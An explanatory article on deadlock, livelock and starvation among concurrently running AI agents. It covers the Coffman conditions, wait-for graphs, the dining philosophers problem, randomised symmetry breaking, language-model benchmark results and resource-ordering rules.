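# Deadlock and livelock among interacting AI agents and robots

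## What it means for agents to be stuck

Deadlock and livelock are two ways that programs running at the same time can keep one another from finishing. In a *deadlock*, every member of a group waits for something that only another member can provide, so none can ever proceed. In a *livelock*, the members keep responding to one another but make no progress on their shared task. Computer scientists have studied these failures since the 1960s, mostly in operating systems and databases. They matter for artificial intelligence because people now run several AI agents at once that share code, machines and floor space.

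An *agent* is a program or robot that chooses its own actions towards a goal. Suppose two agents, A and B, are writing code for the same web shop. A has to rename a function in prices.py, and B has to change the format of the records in orders.py. Each begins by taking a *lock* on its own file, which keeps others from using the file until the lock is released. A then finds that orders.py calls the function it is renaming, so it asks for the lock on orders.py. B finds that prices.py reads the records it is reformatting, so it asks for the lock on prices.py. Neither will release its own file partway through, because a half-finished change would break the shop. Neither agent has made a mistake, but both will wait until someone outside steps in.

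The files are *resources*, meaning anything an agent may have to wait for, such as a database row, a quota of calls to a web service, a length of corridor, or a person's approval.

Some real agents take locks on shared code. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler together. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and deleted the file when it finished. This scheme would not produce the jam in the web shop, because each agent claimed only one task at a time and, if a task was already claimed, picked another instead of waiting.

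Suppose instead that whenever A or B fails to get the second file, it releases the first, pauses for ten seconds and starts over. If the two move in step, both release their files, pause, take the same files back and fail again. This is livelock. Lecture slides from DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, call it "after-you-after-you" and give symmetrical strategies as the typical cause. The slides add that livelock, unlike deadlock, can be escaped. If A is a few seconds late on one round, B gets both files and the cycle ends. A change in timing doesn't help deadlocked agents, because each keeps waiting for the other.

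In *starvation*, one agent waits forever while others progress. Suppose B needs prices.py, but a stream of other agents with small edits always gets access to the file first, so B's part of the project never advances while the rest continues.

### Slow, crashed and wrong

Suppose A has both files and spends eight minutes working out the change. During that time, B's position looks exactly like deadlock, but then A finishes and B carries on. B cannot tell from the length of its wait whether it is deadlocked, because that depends on what A is doing, and in particular on whether A is itself waiting for something.

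A crash is different because the crashed agent is not waiting for anything. If A crashes while it holds the lock on prices.py, B may wait forever, but deleting A's lock is enough to free B. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Wilson Lin, January 2026) reports that in experiments at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, some agents failed while holding locks and others left locks in place by mistake. Engineers often guard against this with a *lease*, a lock that expires automatically after a set time.

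Agents can all finish their tasks and still produce a wrong result, which is different from being stuck. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a file of helper functions and then spends a long while writing new code that calls one of them. Meanwhile, a second agent renames that function. Each agent has completed its task correctly as far as it can tell, but the program no longer runs. In another case, two agents start from the same copy of a file and fix different functions in it, and whichever saves last overwrites the other's work. No agent waited for anything in either case, though one probably should have.

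### Four conditions

*System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971), a survey of deadlock in operating systems, sets out four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to arise, and all four hold for the two coding agents.

1. Mutual exclusion: each task claims sole use of what it needs. A's lock on prices.py keeps B out, and the other way round.
2. Hold and wait: a task keeps what it has while it waits for more. A does not release prices.py when it asks for orders.py. (The survey's own name for this is the "wait for" condition; "hold and wait" is the textbook name, as in the University of Illinois Chicago's *Deadlocks*.)
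3. No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from its holder before the holder gives it up. Nothing in the web shop can pull prices.py away from A.
4. Circular wait: there is a chain of tasks in which each holds something that the next one is requesting, and the chain closes on itself. A holds what B wants, and B holds what A wants.

Coffman and colleagues treat the third condition, no preemption, as a matter of degree. Taking a processor away from a task is easy, because the system only has to save a few registers and the place the task had reached. Taking away a magnetic tape is harder. Where the holder would lose work, they say, the designer may have to rule out preemption. They also allow that a resource may be impossible to preempt only because nobody designed the system to do it. A lock between coding agents seems to be of this kind. Deleting the lock takes a moment, but it is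 hard to decide what to do with a half-finished rename.

Deadlock requires all four conditions, so a rule that reliably removes any one of them prevents it. Carlini's agents did not wait, so they never met the hold-and-wait condition.

Deadlock can also happen without computers. The survey's example is a square of one-way streets with a car stopped at each corner, where every driver needs the space occupied by the next car. The spaces are the resources. Two cars cannot share a space, a car cannot leave its space until it gets the next one, and no crane is coming to lift a car out.

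Coffman and colleagues also reproduce a diagram, due to the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that shows how early the trouble starts. It plots A's progress along one axis and B's along the other, so their joint history is a path that can only go right or up, because neither agent can undo what it has done. The path cannot enter certain rectangles, which represent the combinations in which both agents would be using the same file. Between two such rectangles there is a pocket from which every path is eventually blocked. A and B enter the pocket when the later of them takes its first file. At that moment both are still working and neither is waiting, but deadlock is already certain if each will need the other's file and neither will back out.

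### Drawing who waits for whom

Engineers draw a *wait-for graph* to tell a deadlock from a long wait. It has a dot for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to each agent it waits for. In the web shop, arrows run from A to B and from B back to A, forming a cycle.

The other problems produce different graphs. If A is slow, an arrow runs from B to A and none leaves A. The graph looks the same if A has crashed, so it can rule out deadlock here but cannot distinguish a slow agent from a crashed one. In starvation, the starved agent always has an arrow leaving it, though the arrow may point to a different agent each time. In the polite livelock, arrows hardly form. Lin also mentions agents that tried to acquire locks they already held. If the locking software makes such an agent wait, the arrow starts and ends at the same dot, and the agent is deadlocked with itself.

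Agents that wait for one another in a cycle are stuck for good. Suppose one of them eventually moved again, and consider the first to do so. It was waiting for something that the next agent in the cycle held, so that agent must have released it earlier. But an agent in the cycle releases nothing until it has moved, so the next agent must have moved before the first one did, which is a contradiction.

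That argument uses two assumptions beyond the Coffman conditions. Each resource must have only one copy, so that only its holder can supply it, and each agent must need everything it waits for. If either assumption fails, a cycle may be harmless. Suppose the project has two identical test machines. A is using one of them and waits for orders.py. B has orders.py and waits for either test machine. C is using the other machine and waits for nothing. A waits for B, and B waits for A or C, so there is a cycle. But C will eventually finish, B will take C's machine, complete its work and release orders.py, and A will continue. Coffman and colleagues state the general result that a cycle is necessary and sufficient for deadlock when there is one resource of each type, but only necessary when there are several. Similarly, an agent that needs approval from any one of three people may be able to continue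 as long as one of them isn't stuck.

### The dining philosophers

The best-known example of deadlock, from Dijkstra's *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*, involves five philosophers who alternate between thinking and eating. Each has a fixed place at a round table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Eating their spaghetti takes two forks, so no two neighbours can eat at the same time.

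The obvious routine for a philosopher is to pick up the left fork, then the right fork, eat, and put both down. This works as long as the philosophers get hungry at different times. If all five get hungry at once, each picks up the left fork and waits for the right one, which the neighbour is holding. The wait-for graph is then a ring of five arrows, and the group is in what Dijkstra called the "deadly embrace". Each philosopher follows the same routine, which looks correct and could pass tests for years before the timing caused a deadlock. *DPBench* (2026) uses the same problem to test language models.

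Dijkstra's fix adds a state called hungry between thinking and eating. A hungry philosopher starts to eat only when neither neighbour is eating, and takes both forks at once. The program checks this when a philosopher becomes hungry and, for both neighbours, when a philosopher stops eating. No philosopher holds one fork while waiting for the other, which removes the hold-and-wait condition and so prevents deadlock.

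Dijkstra then points out that his own solution probably isn't acceptable. Suppose philosopher 1 sits between philosophers 0 and 2, and 0 is eating. Before 0 stops, 2 starts, and before 2 stops, 0 gets hungry and starts again. If this repeats, philosopher 1's two forks are never free at the same time, and he starves while the others keep eating. Dijkstra suggested adding a "very hungry" state, which would make the analysis more complicated.

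### Safety, liveness and the price of locks

The philosophers need a guarantee that neighbours never eat at the same time, and another that each hungry philosopher eventually eats. Computer scientists call the first a *safety* property, meaning that nothing bad happens, and the second a *liveness* property, meaning that something good eventually happens.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set P of such runs.

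- P is a safety property if every run outside P has some finite opening stretch after which no continuation can put it back in P. The damage is done, and there is a point at which it was done.
- P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch, whatever has happened in it, has some continuation that puts the run in P. It is never too late.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "both agents finish with working code" combines the safety property "they never finish with broken code" with the liveness property "they finish".

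On their account, freedom from deadlock is a safety property because deadlock is a bad thing that happens at a definite moment. Freedom from starvation is a liveness property. Someone monitoring agents can prove a deadlock from a single snapshot of who waits for whom, given the assumptions above. But no finite log can by itself prove livelock or starvation, because progress might still come after the log ends. Leslie Lamport, in *Liveness* (2024), adds that someone who knows the algorithm may be able to infer that progress will never come. He also notes that a deadline turns the question back into one of safety, since whether something happened within a billion years can in principle be checked after a billion years. A supervisor who stops agents after an hour without progress is relying on such a deadline, and will sometimes stop an agent that was only slow.

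Lamport complains that in work on mutual exclusion, the usual term "deadlock freedom" is confusing because it also means freedom from livelock.

Safety alone is easy to achieve. Lamport observes that a program trivially satisfies mutual exclusion if no process ever enters its critical section (the stretch of code where it uses the shared resource). Likewise, A and B, deadlocked in the web shop, will never corrupt each other's files. Ensuring liveness as well is harder, and locking, the usual way to get correct results, adds to the difficulty.

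*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example measured on a live computer cluster. A faulty update had left three services running a bad image (the packaged copy of a program that the cluster runs). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a "canary" for one of them, a trial copy that would later take a small share of real traffic. A listed the services at the start. At 4.5 seconds B looked up its service's image, which was the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the canary. Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad image. A run is *serializable* if its outcome matches what the agents would have produced by running one after another, in some order. This run was not serializable, because the canary would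 have ended up on the good image if either agent had finished before the other began.

With locks, the same timetable ends in deadlock. Under the ordinary rules, several agents may read an item at once, but an agent needs exclusive access to change it, and each agent keeps its locks until it has finished. The example also assumes that A's lock covers the list of services as well as the services on it. A reads the list and B reads its service's image without conflict. At 6.1 seconds, B tries to add a canary to the list and has to wait for A. At 8.2 seconds, A tries to repair the service whose image B has read and has to wait for B. The locks prevent the bad canary, but neither agent can continue.

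That trade can make sense because a deadlock is at least detectable with a wait-for graph, whereas the canary would have raised no alarm until the next release.

### How language-model agents differ from ordinary programs

A *language-model agent* is built around a model that takes in text and generates more text. The model's input is its *context*, which consists of its instructions, what it has written so far, and the results of its earlier actions. It acts by generating *tool calls*, which are requests such as "read this file" or "run the tests". Ordinary software carries out each request and adds the result to the end of the context, and the model continues from there. Tool calls are the agent's only channel to anything it shares with other agents, as Lyu and colleagues point out, so it treats what it read ten minutes ago as current until it reads again or a message arrives.

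Often an *orchestrator*, which is an agent or program, hands out tasks to other agents and collects their results. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a version with a lead agent, teammates that each have their own context, a mailbox for messages, and a shared list from which teammates claim tasks. Teammates cannot claim a task until every task it depends on is complete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to deal with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

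A cycle of agents waiting on one another blocks them just as it would block any other programs. But these agents differ from ordinary programs in ways that affect how often they get stuck and how serious the consequences are.

A single step can take an agent minutes. Yang and colleagues put the model's reasoning at seconds to minutes, against milliseconds for the tool call that follows. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) contrasts this with database theory, which assumes that a program relies on what it has read only for a bounded time. Lyu and colleagues conclude that with locks held for minutes, deadlocks "become routine rather than exceptional". Slowness alone can't fully explain this, because if every program on a machine ran a thousand times slower, the same collisions would happen in the same order, only later. The risk depends on the share of the time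 that agents hold things others want, and agents launched together on one job, each keeping its locks to the end, hold them for nearly all of it. Even without deadlock, waiting reduces throughput. In Lin's experiments, twenty agents that coordinated through a locked file slowed to the effective throughput of two or three. Agents may also misjudge how long they have waited. Carlini found that his could not tell time and would spend hours running tests.

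Another difference is that a language-model agent does not know in advance what it will need. Agent A didn't know it would have to change orders.py until it read the file. Lyu and colleagues note that plans emerge during execution, and that agents read very broadly, searching entire code repositories for one name. Schemes that require each party to declare its needs before it starts therefore don't work. This is a difference of degree, however, since such schemes have never been popular with ordinary software either. A University of Virginia course text says its author knows of no modern program that uses the best-known one.

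Finally, these agents follow rules only most of the time. An ordinary program releases a lock whenever it reaches the instruction to do so, while an agent with the same instruction in its context will probably release it but may not. Lin's agents held locks for too long, forgot about them, and sometimes updated the shared file without taking the lock at all. He gives no counts, and his agents ran on models from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well lapse less often. Much also depends on whether software enforces the rule or it is only a sentence in the context. In Carlini's project, when two agents went for the same task, the version-control system blocked the later one.

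Only some lapses in using locks leave agents stuck. An agent that forgets to release a lock can leave all the others waiting, even though the wait-for graph has no cycle. Ignoring the lock and writing to the file anyway avoids deadlock over it, but the agent may well overwrite the work the lock was meant to protect.

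## Identical agents that choose at the same moment

People who run several agents at once often run copies of one model with the same instructions. Copies tend to reach for the same thing first, and if they also act at the same moment, they can all block one another. In the extreme case of the dining philosophers, Lehmann and Rabin (1981) proved in *On the Advantages of Free Choice* that if the philosophers are identical and *deterministic*, meaning that the same situation always produces the same action, no set of instructions can guarantee that any of them will ever eat. They also showed that letting each philosopher flip a coin solves the problem.

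### Why identical philosophers stay identical

The proof assumes that the table has no central memory or scheduler. A philosopher can only read and change the two nearest forks and any information stored with them. The proof also assumes a symmetric start: all the philosophers run the same program, begin in the same state and have no identifying names or numbers. Earlier published solutions, including Dijkstra's, all relied on some kind of central scheduler.

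Now imagine an outside scheduler that goes round the table, lets each philosopher take one small step, and then starts another round.

1. At the start of a round, all the philosophers are in the same state and all the forks look alike.
2. Because the philosophers are deterministic, they all choose the same step, such as "take the left fork if it is there".
3. Each step involves one fork, on the same side for everyone, so no two philosophers touch the same fork in that round. Nobody sees a change that a neighbour has just made, and everyone gets the same result.
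4. The round therefore ends with all the philosophers in the same state again, and so does every later round.
5. If one philosopher were eating at the end of a round, all five would be. That would take ten forks, and there are only five. So nobody ever eats.

A cleverer program doesn't help. If each philosopher puts down the left fork when the right one is taken, all five keep picking up and putting down their forks at the same time. This is livelock, as with the two coding agents that kept releasing their files. The theorem covers livelock too, because Lehmann and Rabin call a system deadlock-free only if someone eventually eats whenever someone is hungry.

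Identical agents do not always get stuck. The theorem shows that one possible schedule starves them all, so no program can guarantee that they will eat. Usually, though, one agent happens to run slightly faster than its neighbour, which breaks the symmetry. This is less likely when something launches all the agents at once or makes them act in rounds.

### A coin for each philosopher

In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, a hungry philosopher does the following:

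1. Flip a coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until the fork on that side is free, and take it.
3. If the other fork is free, take it too, eat, and put both down.
4. Otherwise, put the first fork down and go back to step 1.

A philosopher never waits while holding a fork, so the hold-and-wait condition fails and strict deadlock cannot occur. The coin is there to prevent livelock. Suppose Plato sits to the left of Aristotle, and Plato's coin comes up left while Aristotle's comes up right. Each starts with the fork farther from the other, so the fork between them is the second choice for both. Whichever philosopher reaches for it first will normally find it there and eat. Lehmann and Rabin show that, as long as both keep picking up forks, there is at least an even chance that one of them eats within two more flips. They also show that such pairs keep occurring while everyone keeps flipping,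 so the probability that nobody ever eats is zero.

This holds for any timetable that keeps giving every philosopher turns, even if an adversary who knows every past coin flip but no future ones chooses who moves next. According to the paper, proofs of this kind are "extremely slippery", and its own followed several incorrect ones.

PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for a program that checks probabilistic systems, gives Lynch, Saias and Segala's bound on how long the philosophers might wait for one of them to eat. If no hungry philosopher waits more than one unit of time for a turn, someone eats within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. If nobody does, someone is still hungry and the bound applies again. The chance that nobody has eaten after 20 such periods is therefore at most (7/8)^20, or about 7%, and the average wait until someone eats is at most 8 × 13 = 104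 units, even in the worst case. Lehmann and Rabin had in mind processors that act about once a millisecond, so a few failed attempts would take almost no time, but for a language-model agent a unit could be a minute.

The guarantee also covers only the group as a whole, and under some schedules all but one of the philosophers starve with probability one. Lehmann and Rabin therefore add a "courteous" version, in which philosophers tell their neighbours when they are hungry and each fork carries a record of which of the two philosophers sharing it ate last. A philosopher may not take a first fork if the neighbour who shares it is hungry and the philosopher was the last of the two to eat. With that change, every hungry philosopher eats with probability one.

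Both versions depend on the philosophers sitting in a ring. In *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) showed that both versions fail for some other patterns of sharing, and proposed an algorithm based on random priorities instead. This limitation is relevant to coding agents that share a repository, because their pattern of sharing is rarely a ring.

### Language models at the table

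Najmul Hasan and Prashanth BusiReddyGari built DPBench to see how language models handle the same problem. The impossibility proof does not apply to their agents, because a language model usually generates text partly at random, so two copies can act differently, and because DPBench gives each philosopher a name. The agents could therefore break the symmetry, and DPBench tests whether they do.

At each step, an agent learns which forks it holds, whether its two forks are available and how many meals it has eaten. It then grabs its left or right fork, releases whatever it holds, or waits. An agent with both forks eats, and the forks automatically return to the table. By default, the agents receive an explanation of deadlock and instructions to avoid it, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. In simultaneous mode, all the agents choose from the same snapshot of the table, while in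 sequential mode they take turns, so each can see what the others have done.

The benchmark flags a deadlock when every philosopher holds one fork and waits for the other. Episodes have a step limit, and timeouts also count as deadlocks. The baseline is a program that picks its actions at random. These are the results for five philosophers who cannot send messages, with 95% confidence intervals for the simultaneous rates:

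| Agent | Episodes per mode | Deadlocks, simultaneous | Deadlocks, sequential | Group meals per step, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11.2–46.9) | 0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34.2–74.2) | 60% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48.1–85.5) | 25% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74.4–96.5) | 0% | 0.146 |
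| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% | 0.303 |

When acting simultaneously, all five models deadlocked more often than random choice, though GPT-5.2's interval overlaps the baseline's. Three of them still ate more than the random baseline because they used their forks well in the episodes that did not deadlock.

Taking turns solved the problem for GPT-5.2, Llama and Gemini, but not for Claude or Grok. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to a tendency to choose waiting in sequential mode. If they are right, many of those sequential "deadlocks" are probably timeouts in which no agent reached for a fork, rather than rings of agents each holding one.

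### What changed the result

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst, in simultaneous mode:

| Change | Episodes | Deadlocks | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.532 |
| Prompt with the rules but no goal | 20 | 100% | 0.000 |
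| Prompt to predict the neighbours first | 20 | 5% | 0.585 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% | 0.275 |
| Prompt with an odd-even fork rule | 20 | 0% | 0.733 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.272 |
| Memory of three steps and one round of messages | 20 | 80% | 0.168 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.111 |

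One round of messages had no detectable effect on deadlock, while three rounds eliminated it. The symmetry argument may explain why. In a single round, every agent announces its plan before reading anyone else's, so agents that think alike send similar messages and learn little. With more rounds, they can respond to one another and settle who goes first.

The prompt to predict the neighbours also included advice to choose something that would work even if the neighbours reasoned the same way, and to consider waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab. So its success doesn't show that prediction alone was enough. The prompt to wait sometimes is closer to Lehmann and Rabin's coin flip, except that it randomizes the timing instead of the choice of side. This second prompt prevented deadlock but yielded only about half as many meals as the prediction prompt.

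The odd-even rule produced the most meals at a table of five. Under this rule, even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left, and nobody takes the other fork until they hold the first. The philosophers are numbered 0 to 4. Fork F1 lies between philosophers 0 and 1, F2 between 1 and 2, and so on round to F0, between 4 and 0. Philosopher 0's right fork is F1.

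| Philosopher | First fork | Second fork |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F1 | F0 |
| 1 | F1 | F2 |
| 2 | F3 | F2 |
| 3 | F3 | F4 |
| 4 | F0 | F4 |

Suppose all the philosophers reach for a fork at once. Philosophers 0 and 1 compete for F1, 2 and 3 compete for F3, and 4 takes F0 unopposed. If 0 and 2 win, philosopher 2 then takes F2 and philosopher 4 takes F4, and both eat. Philosopher 0 waits for F0 and gets it when 4 finishes.

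No other order of events can produce a deadlock either. Philosophers wait only for their neighbours, and two neighbours cannot be waiting for each other, because they share only one fork. A cycle of waiting would have to go all the way round the table, with every philosopher holding a first fork and waiting for a second. But philosophers 0 and 1 have the same first fork, so they can't both be holding it. The rule is a simple case of taking resources in a fixed order, a general method of preventing deadlock.

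It does not prevent starvation, though. If the lower-numbered philosopher wins every tie, philosophers 1 and 3 never get a fork. Assuming that eating takes a separate step, the other three then eat 11 meals in every 15 steps, or 0.733 per step. Gemini's agents averaged exactly that rate, with no variation across the 20 episodes. This condition also had the lowest fairness score in the study, so two of the five philosophers probably never ate.

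The improvement with ten philosophers is weak evidence of better coordination. A ring of ten jams only if all ten hold a fork on the same side. If each philosopher independently reached left nine times out of ten, all of them would reach the same way 59% of the time at a table of five, but only 35% of the time at a table of ten. If each flipped a fair coin, the chances would be 1 in 16 and 1 in 512. Random choice also improved, from 13.3% to zero. Ten coding agents that all need the same two files would not benefit from being a larger group, because any two of them can form a cycle.

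### Does the protocol decide?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether the same model coordinates or deadlocks depends on the protocol and not on the model's capability, but their results suggest that the model matters too. Changing the prompt or adding rounds of messages took Gemini from almost constant failure to almost none. Under a single protocol, however, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%, and the confidence intervals don't overlap despite the small samples. Most of the changes were tested only on Gemini, so it is unclear whether they would help other models as much, or whether a better model would need them.

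The deadlock test can also flag states that do not meet the definition of deadlock. When all five philosophers hold one fork each, any of them could still release their fork on the next step, and the others could then continue. A flagged state is permanent only if none of them would release a fork.

The first version of the paper, which covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, drew different conclusions. It reported that models succeed when they take turns but fail badly when they act simultaneously, with deadlock rates of 95–100% in some conditions. It also reported that communication did not solve the problem and could make it worse. In the revision, Claude does no better when taking turns than when acting simultaneously, and three rounds of messages solve the problem for Gemini. The original explanation, that copies collide because they reach the same action by the same reasoning,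 still fits the simultaneous results but doesn't account for Claude's results when taking turns.

Newer models have since replaced all five. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested some of the successors in a close variant of the experiment. Here the philosophers took turns for five rounds, in an order shuffled every round. An episode ended early if every philosopher held one fork and was waiting for the other. At a table of five, with 30 episodes per model, this happened in 10% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53% for GPT-5.4 and 87% for Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model.

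All the models used the same protocol, so the model clearly matters. The setup may matter too. In DPBench's sequential mode, where agents take turns, GPT-5.2 never deadlocked, but its successor deadlocked in more than half of the episodes. The later prompt was also different. It gave each philosopher the goal of eating as many meals as possible and did not mention the group's total, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the prompt.

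Agents with a low deadlock rate may still make no progress. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes with five philosophers at the table, but its philosophers never ate. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B with a reward for both eating and avoiding deadlock. After one training run, it deadlocked in 90% of episodes and its philosophers ate less than before.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, at least for stronger models. *TraceFix* (2026) tests whether models can design protocols for groups of agents. On a dining philosophers problem with seven philosophers, the model produced a correct fixed order for taking forks at its first attempt. But it was writing one rule for the whole table, whereas an agent choosing for a single seat has to guess whether the other copies will follow the same rule.

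### How alike copies of a model behave

Copies of a model can make the same choice even when nobody has asked them to. Anthropic simultaneously started 30 agents built on one model and told them to build a game together. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a swarm whose agents could talk to one another and were free to build anything impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program.

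None of these was a deadlock, and a clash of branch names is easy to fix. But the agents collided even with a nearly unlimited choice of names, so copies choosing between a left and a right fork are unlikely to spread out by themselves. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) reports the same tendency in simpler tasks. Copies of a model that saw the same scene went for the same target. In a cooking game, they went to the same station, and none of them prepared the ingredients it needed. Having each agent predict the other did not reliably help, because an agent that imagines a copy of itself is as uncertain about the copy's choice as about its own.

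*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without messages. Each model knew it was playing a copy of itself. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint result to +1 for the best, and zero is what the players would get from the worst equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy. Many of the small open-weight models did well when the players had to make the same choice, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the game that required different choices.

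By the symmetry argument, two copies with identical inputs could not do that well on average, because even if each flipped a fair coin, they would collide half the time when there were two options. Something must therefore have differed between the copies. The experimenters queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have been enough, although Sinishaw and colleagues write in their discussion that the players had no index to break the tie. Stronger models may be better at using such small differences.

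### Whether a model can flip a coin

Lehmann and Rabin's solution needs each agent to make its own random choice, which language models do unreliably. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), some models gave nearly even results when asked to simulate a coin toss in one language, but heavily favoured one side in another. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that stronger models produce much better random numbers when they use tools. But code written by a model often sets a fixed *seed*, the starting value from which a program computes its random numbers. Two agents that run the same code with the same seed will make the same "random" choices as each other.

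A biased coin can be good enough, as long as the agents' flips are independent. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested for this independence. Groups of four identical agents had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if about a third of them took part. Each prompt could also contain an identifier, a long string of digits unrelated to the task.

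GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked well when each copy had its own random identifier. When all four copies had the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of groups for Sol and 88% for Gemini. If the copies had chosen independently, this would have happened in 19% and 22% of groups.

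Distinct identifiers didn't always help. Many systems create identifiers that begin with the current time, so those created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. When copies had identifiers like these, almost all of them took part. Telling copies to choose at random and independently of the others helped only somewhat. When the copies shared an identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous despite this instruction.

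Copies given identical prompts do not always act alike. With no identifier, 39% of Sol's groups were unanimous, close to the 33% expected by chance, although Gemini's copies never took part. The reliable method was to give each copy a private random number. Sol, Gemini and a third model, GPT-6 Luna, then took part exactly when their number was below one third, in all 768 answers. For agents competing over files, this suggests that ordinary software should generate the random numbers and pass each agent its own.

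## Rules that make circular waiting impossible

The philosophers' odd-even rule prevented deadlock without any random choice by making a cycle of waiting impossible. Operating systems and databases use several more general rules for the same purpose, most of which remove one of the four Coffman conditions. These rules were designed for programs that always follow them and, in some cases, know in advance what they will need. Language-model agents often don't follow rules consistently or know their needs in advance.

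Mutual exclusion is the hardest condition to remove, since two agents that edit one file at once will usually damage it. Giving each agent its own copy of the project removes the condition, and Yang and colleagues list a separate branch for each subtask among their options. But the agents still have to merge their copies, and they may discover a conflict only after both have done the work. The other rules keep exclusive locks and remove one of the other conditions.

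### One fixed order for all resources

Circular waiting is impossible if every resource has a number and an agent may request a resource only if its number is higher than that of anything the agent already holds. If there were a cycle, each agent in it would be waiting for a resource with a higher number than anything it holds, and the next agent would hold that resource. Each agent's highest number would therefore be greater than that of the agent before it. Since the cycle leads back to the first agent, that agent's highest number would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

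In the web shop, suppose the order is alphabetical, so orders.py comes before prices.py. B holds orders.py and may ask for prices.py. A holds prices.py when it finds that it needs orders.py, so it may not ask. It must release prices.py, take orders.py, and then request prices.py again. Before releasing prices.py, A must undo its half-finished rename or save it somewhere else. When A gets the file back, it must reread it, because B may have changed it.

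Agents therefore don't need to know in advance which resources they'll need, but they can lose work if they discover a need late. Some of Lin's agents requested locks they already held, which the rule also prevents because each new lock must have a higher number than any the agent holds.

A language-model agent can break the rule by taking locks in the order it comes across the files. Some evidence suggests that order is what these agents get wrong most. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models written procedures to carry out with simple arithmetic tools, then checked the record of each run. The models passed 65–100% of the checks on whether they had taken the right branch of a procedure, but only 11–69% of the checks on the overall order of their calls. One cause was that models sent calls together when they should have made them one at a time. Sending lock requests together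 would do no harm if the locking software sorted each batch before acting on it.

A fixed order does not prevent starvation, as the example of philosophers 1 and 3 showed. A first-come, first-served queue at each lock prevents it, provided every agent eventually releases what it holds.

### Taking everything at once

An agent that takes all it needs in one step, or else takes nothing, never holds one resource while waiting for another. Dijkstra's hungry philosophers picked up their two forks this way. *Operational methods in semantics* (2025), a course text on the theory of programs, calls the general strategy pessimistic because a task gains control of every relevant resource before it runs. The agent has to take everything in a single step, because two agents that each collect their locks one by one before starting work can still deadlock while collecting them.

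Colorado State University recommends claiming all resources at the start for programs with a single burst of activity, but notes in its comparison of ways to handle deadlock that this leaves resources underused. The method is a poor fit for a coding agent, which discovers what it needs as it works. The agent can either claim far more than it is likely to need, such as the whole repository, or risk claiming too little and having to release everything and start again with a longer list.

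Nikolaev (2026), in *Claim Plane*, compared broad claims with late ones in a very small test. A planning model listed the parts of the code that each task would definitely change and the parts it might change. In one version, each agent claimed the whole list before starting. In another, it claimed only the definite items, and asked for each of the others when it first tried to write there. The agents worked on six pairs of programming tasks:

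| Method | Pairs that passed | Pairs run one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claim the whole list first | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claim possible items when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Always one after the other | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Claiming the whole list gave the best results, but the lists were so long that every pair overlapped, so nothing ran in parallel. The agents in the last row also worked one after the other but passed only four pairs, so a difference of two pairs may be chance. The agents also knew where in the code to start looking from the benchmark's reference solutions, which no real project would have.

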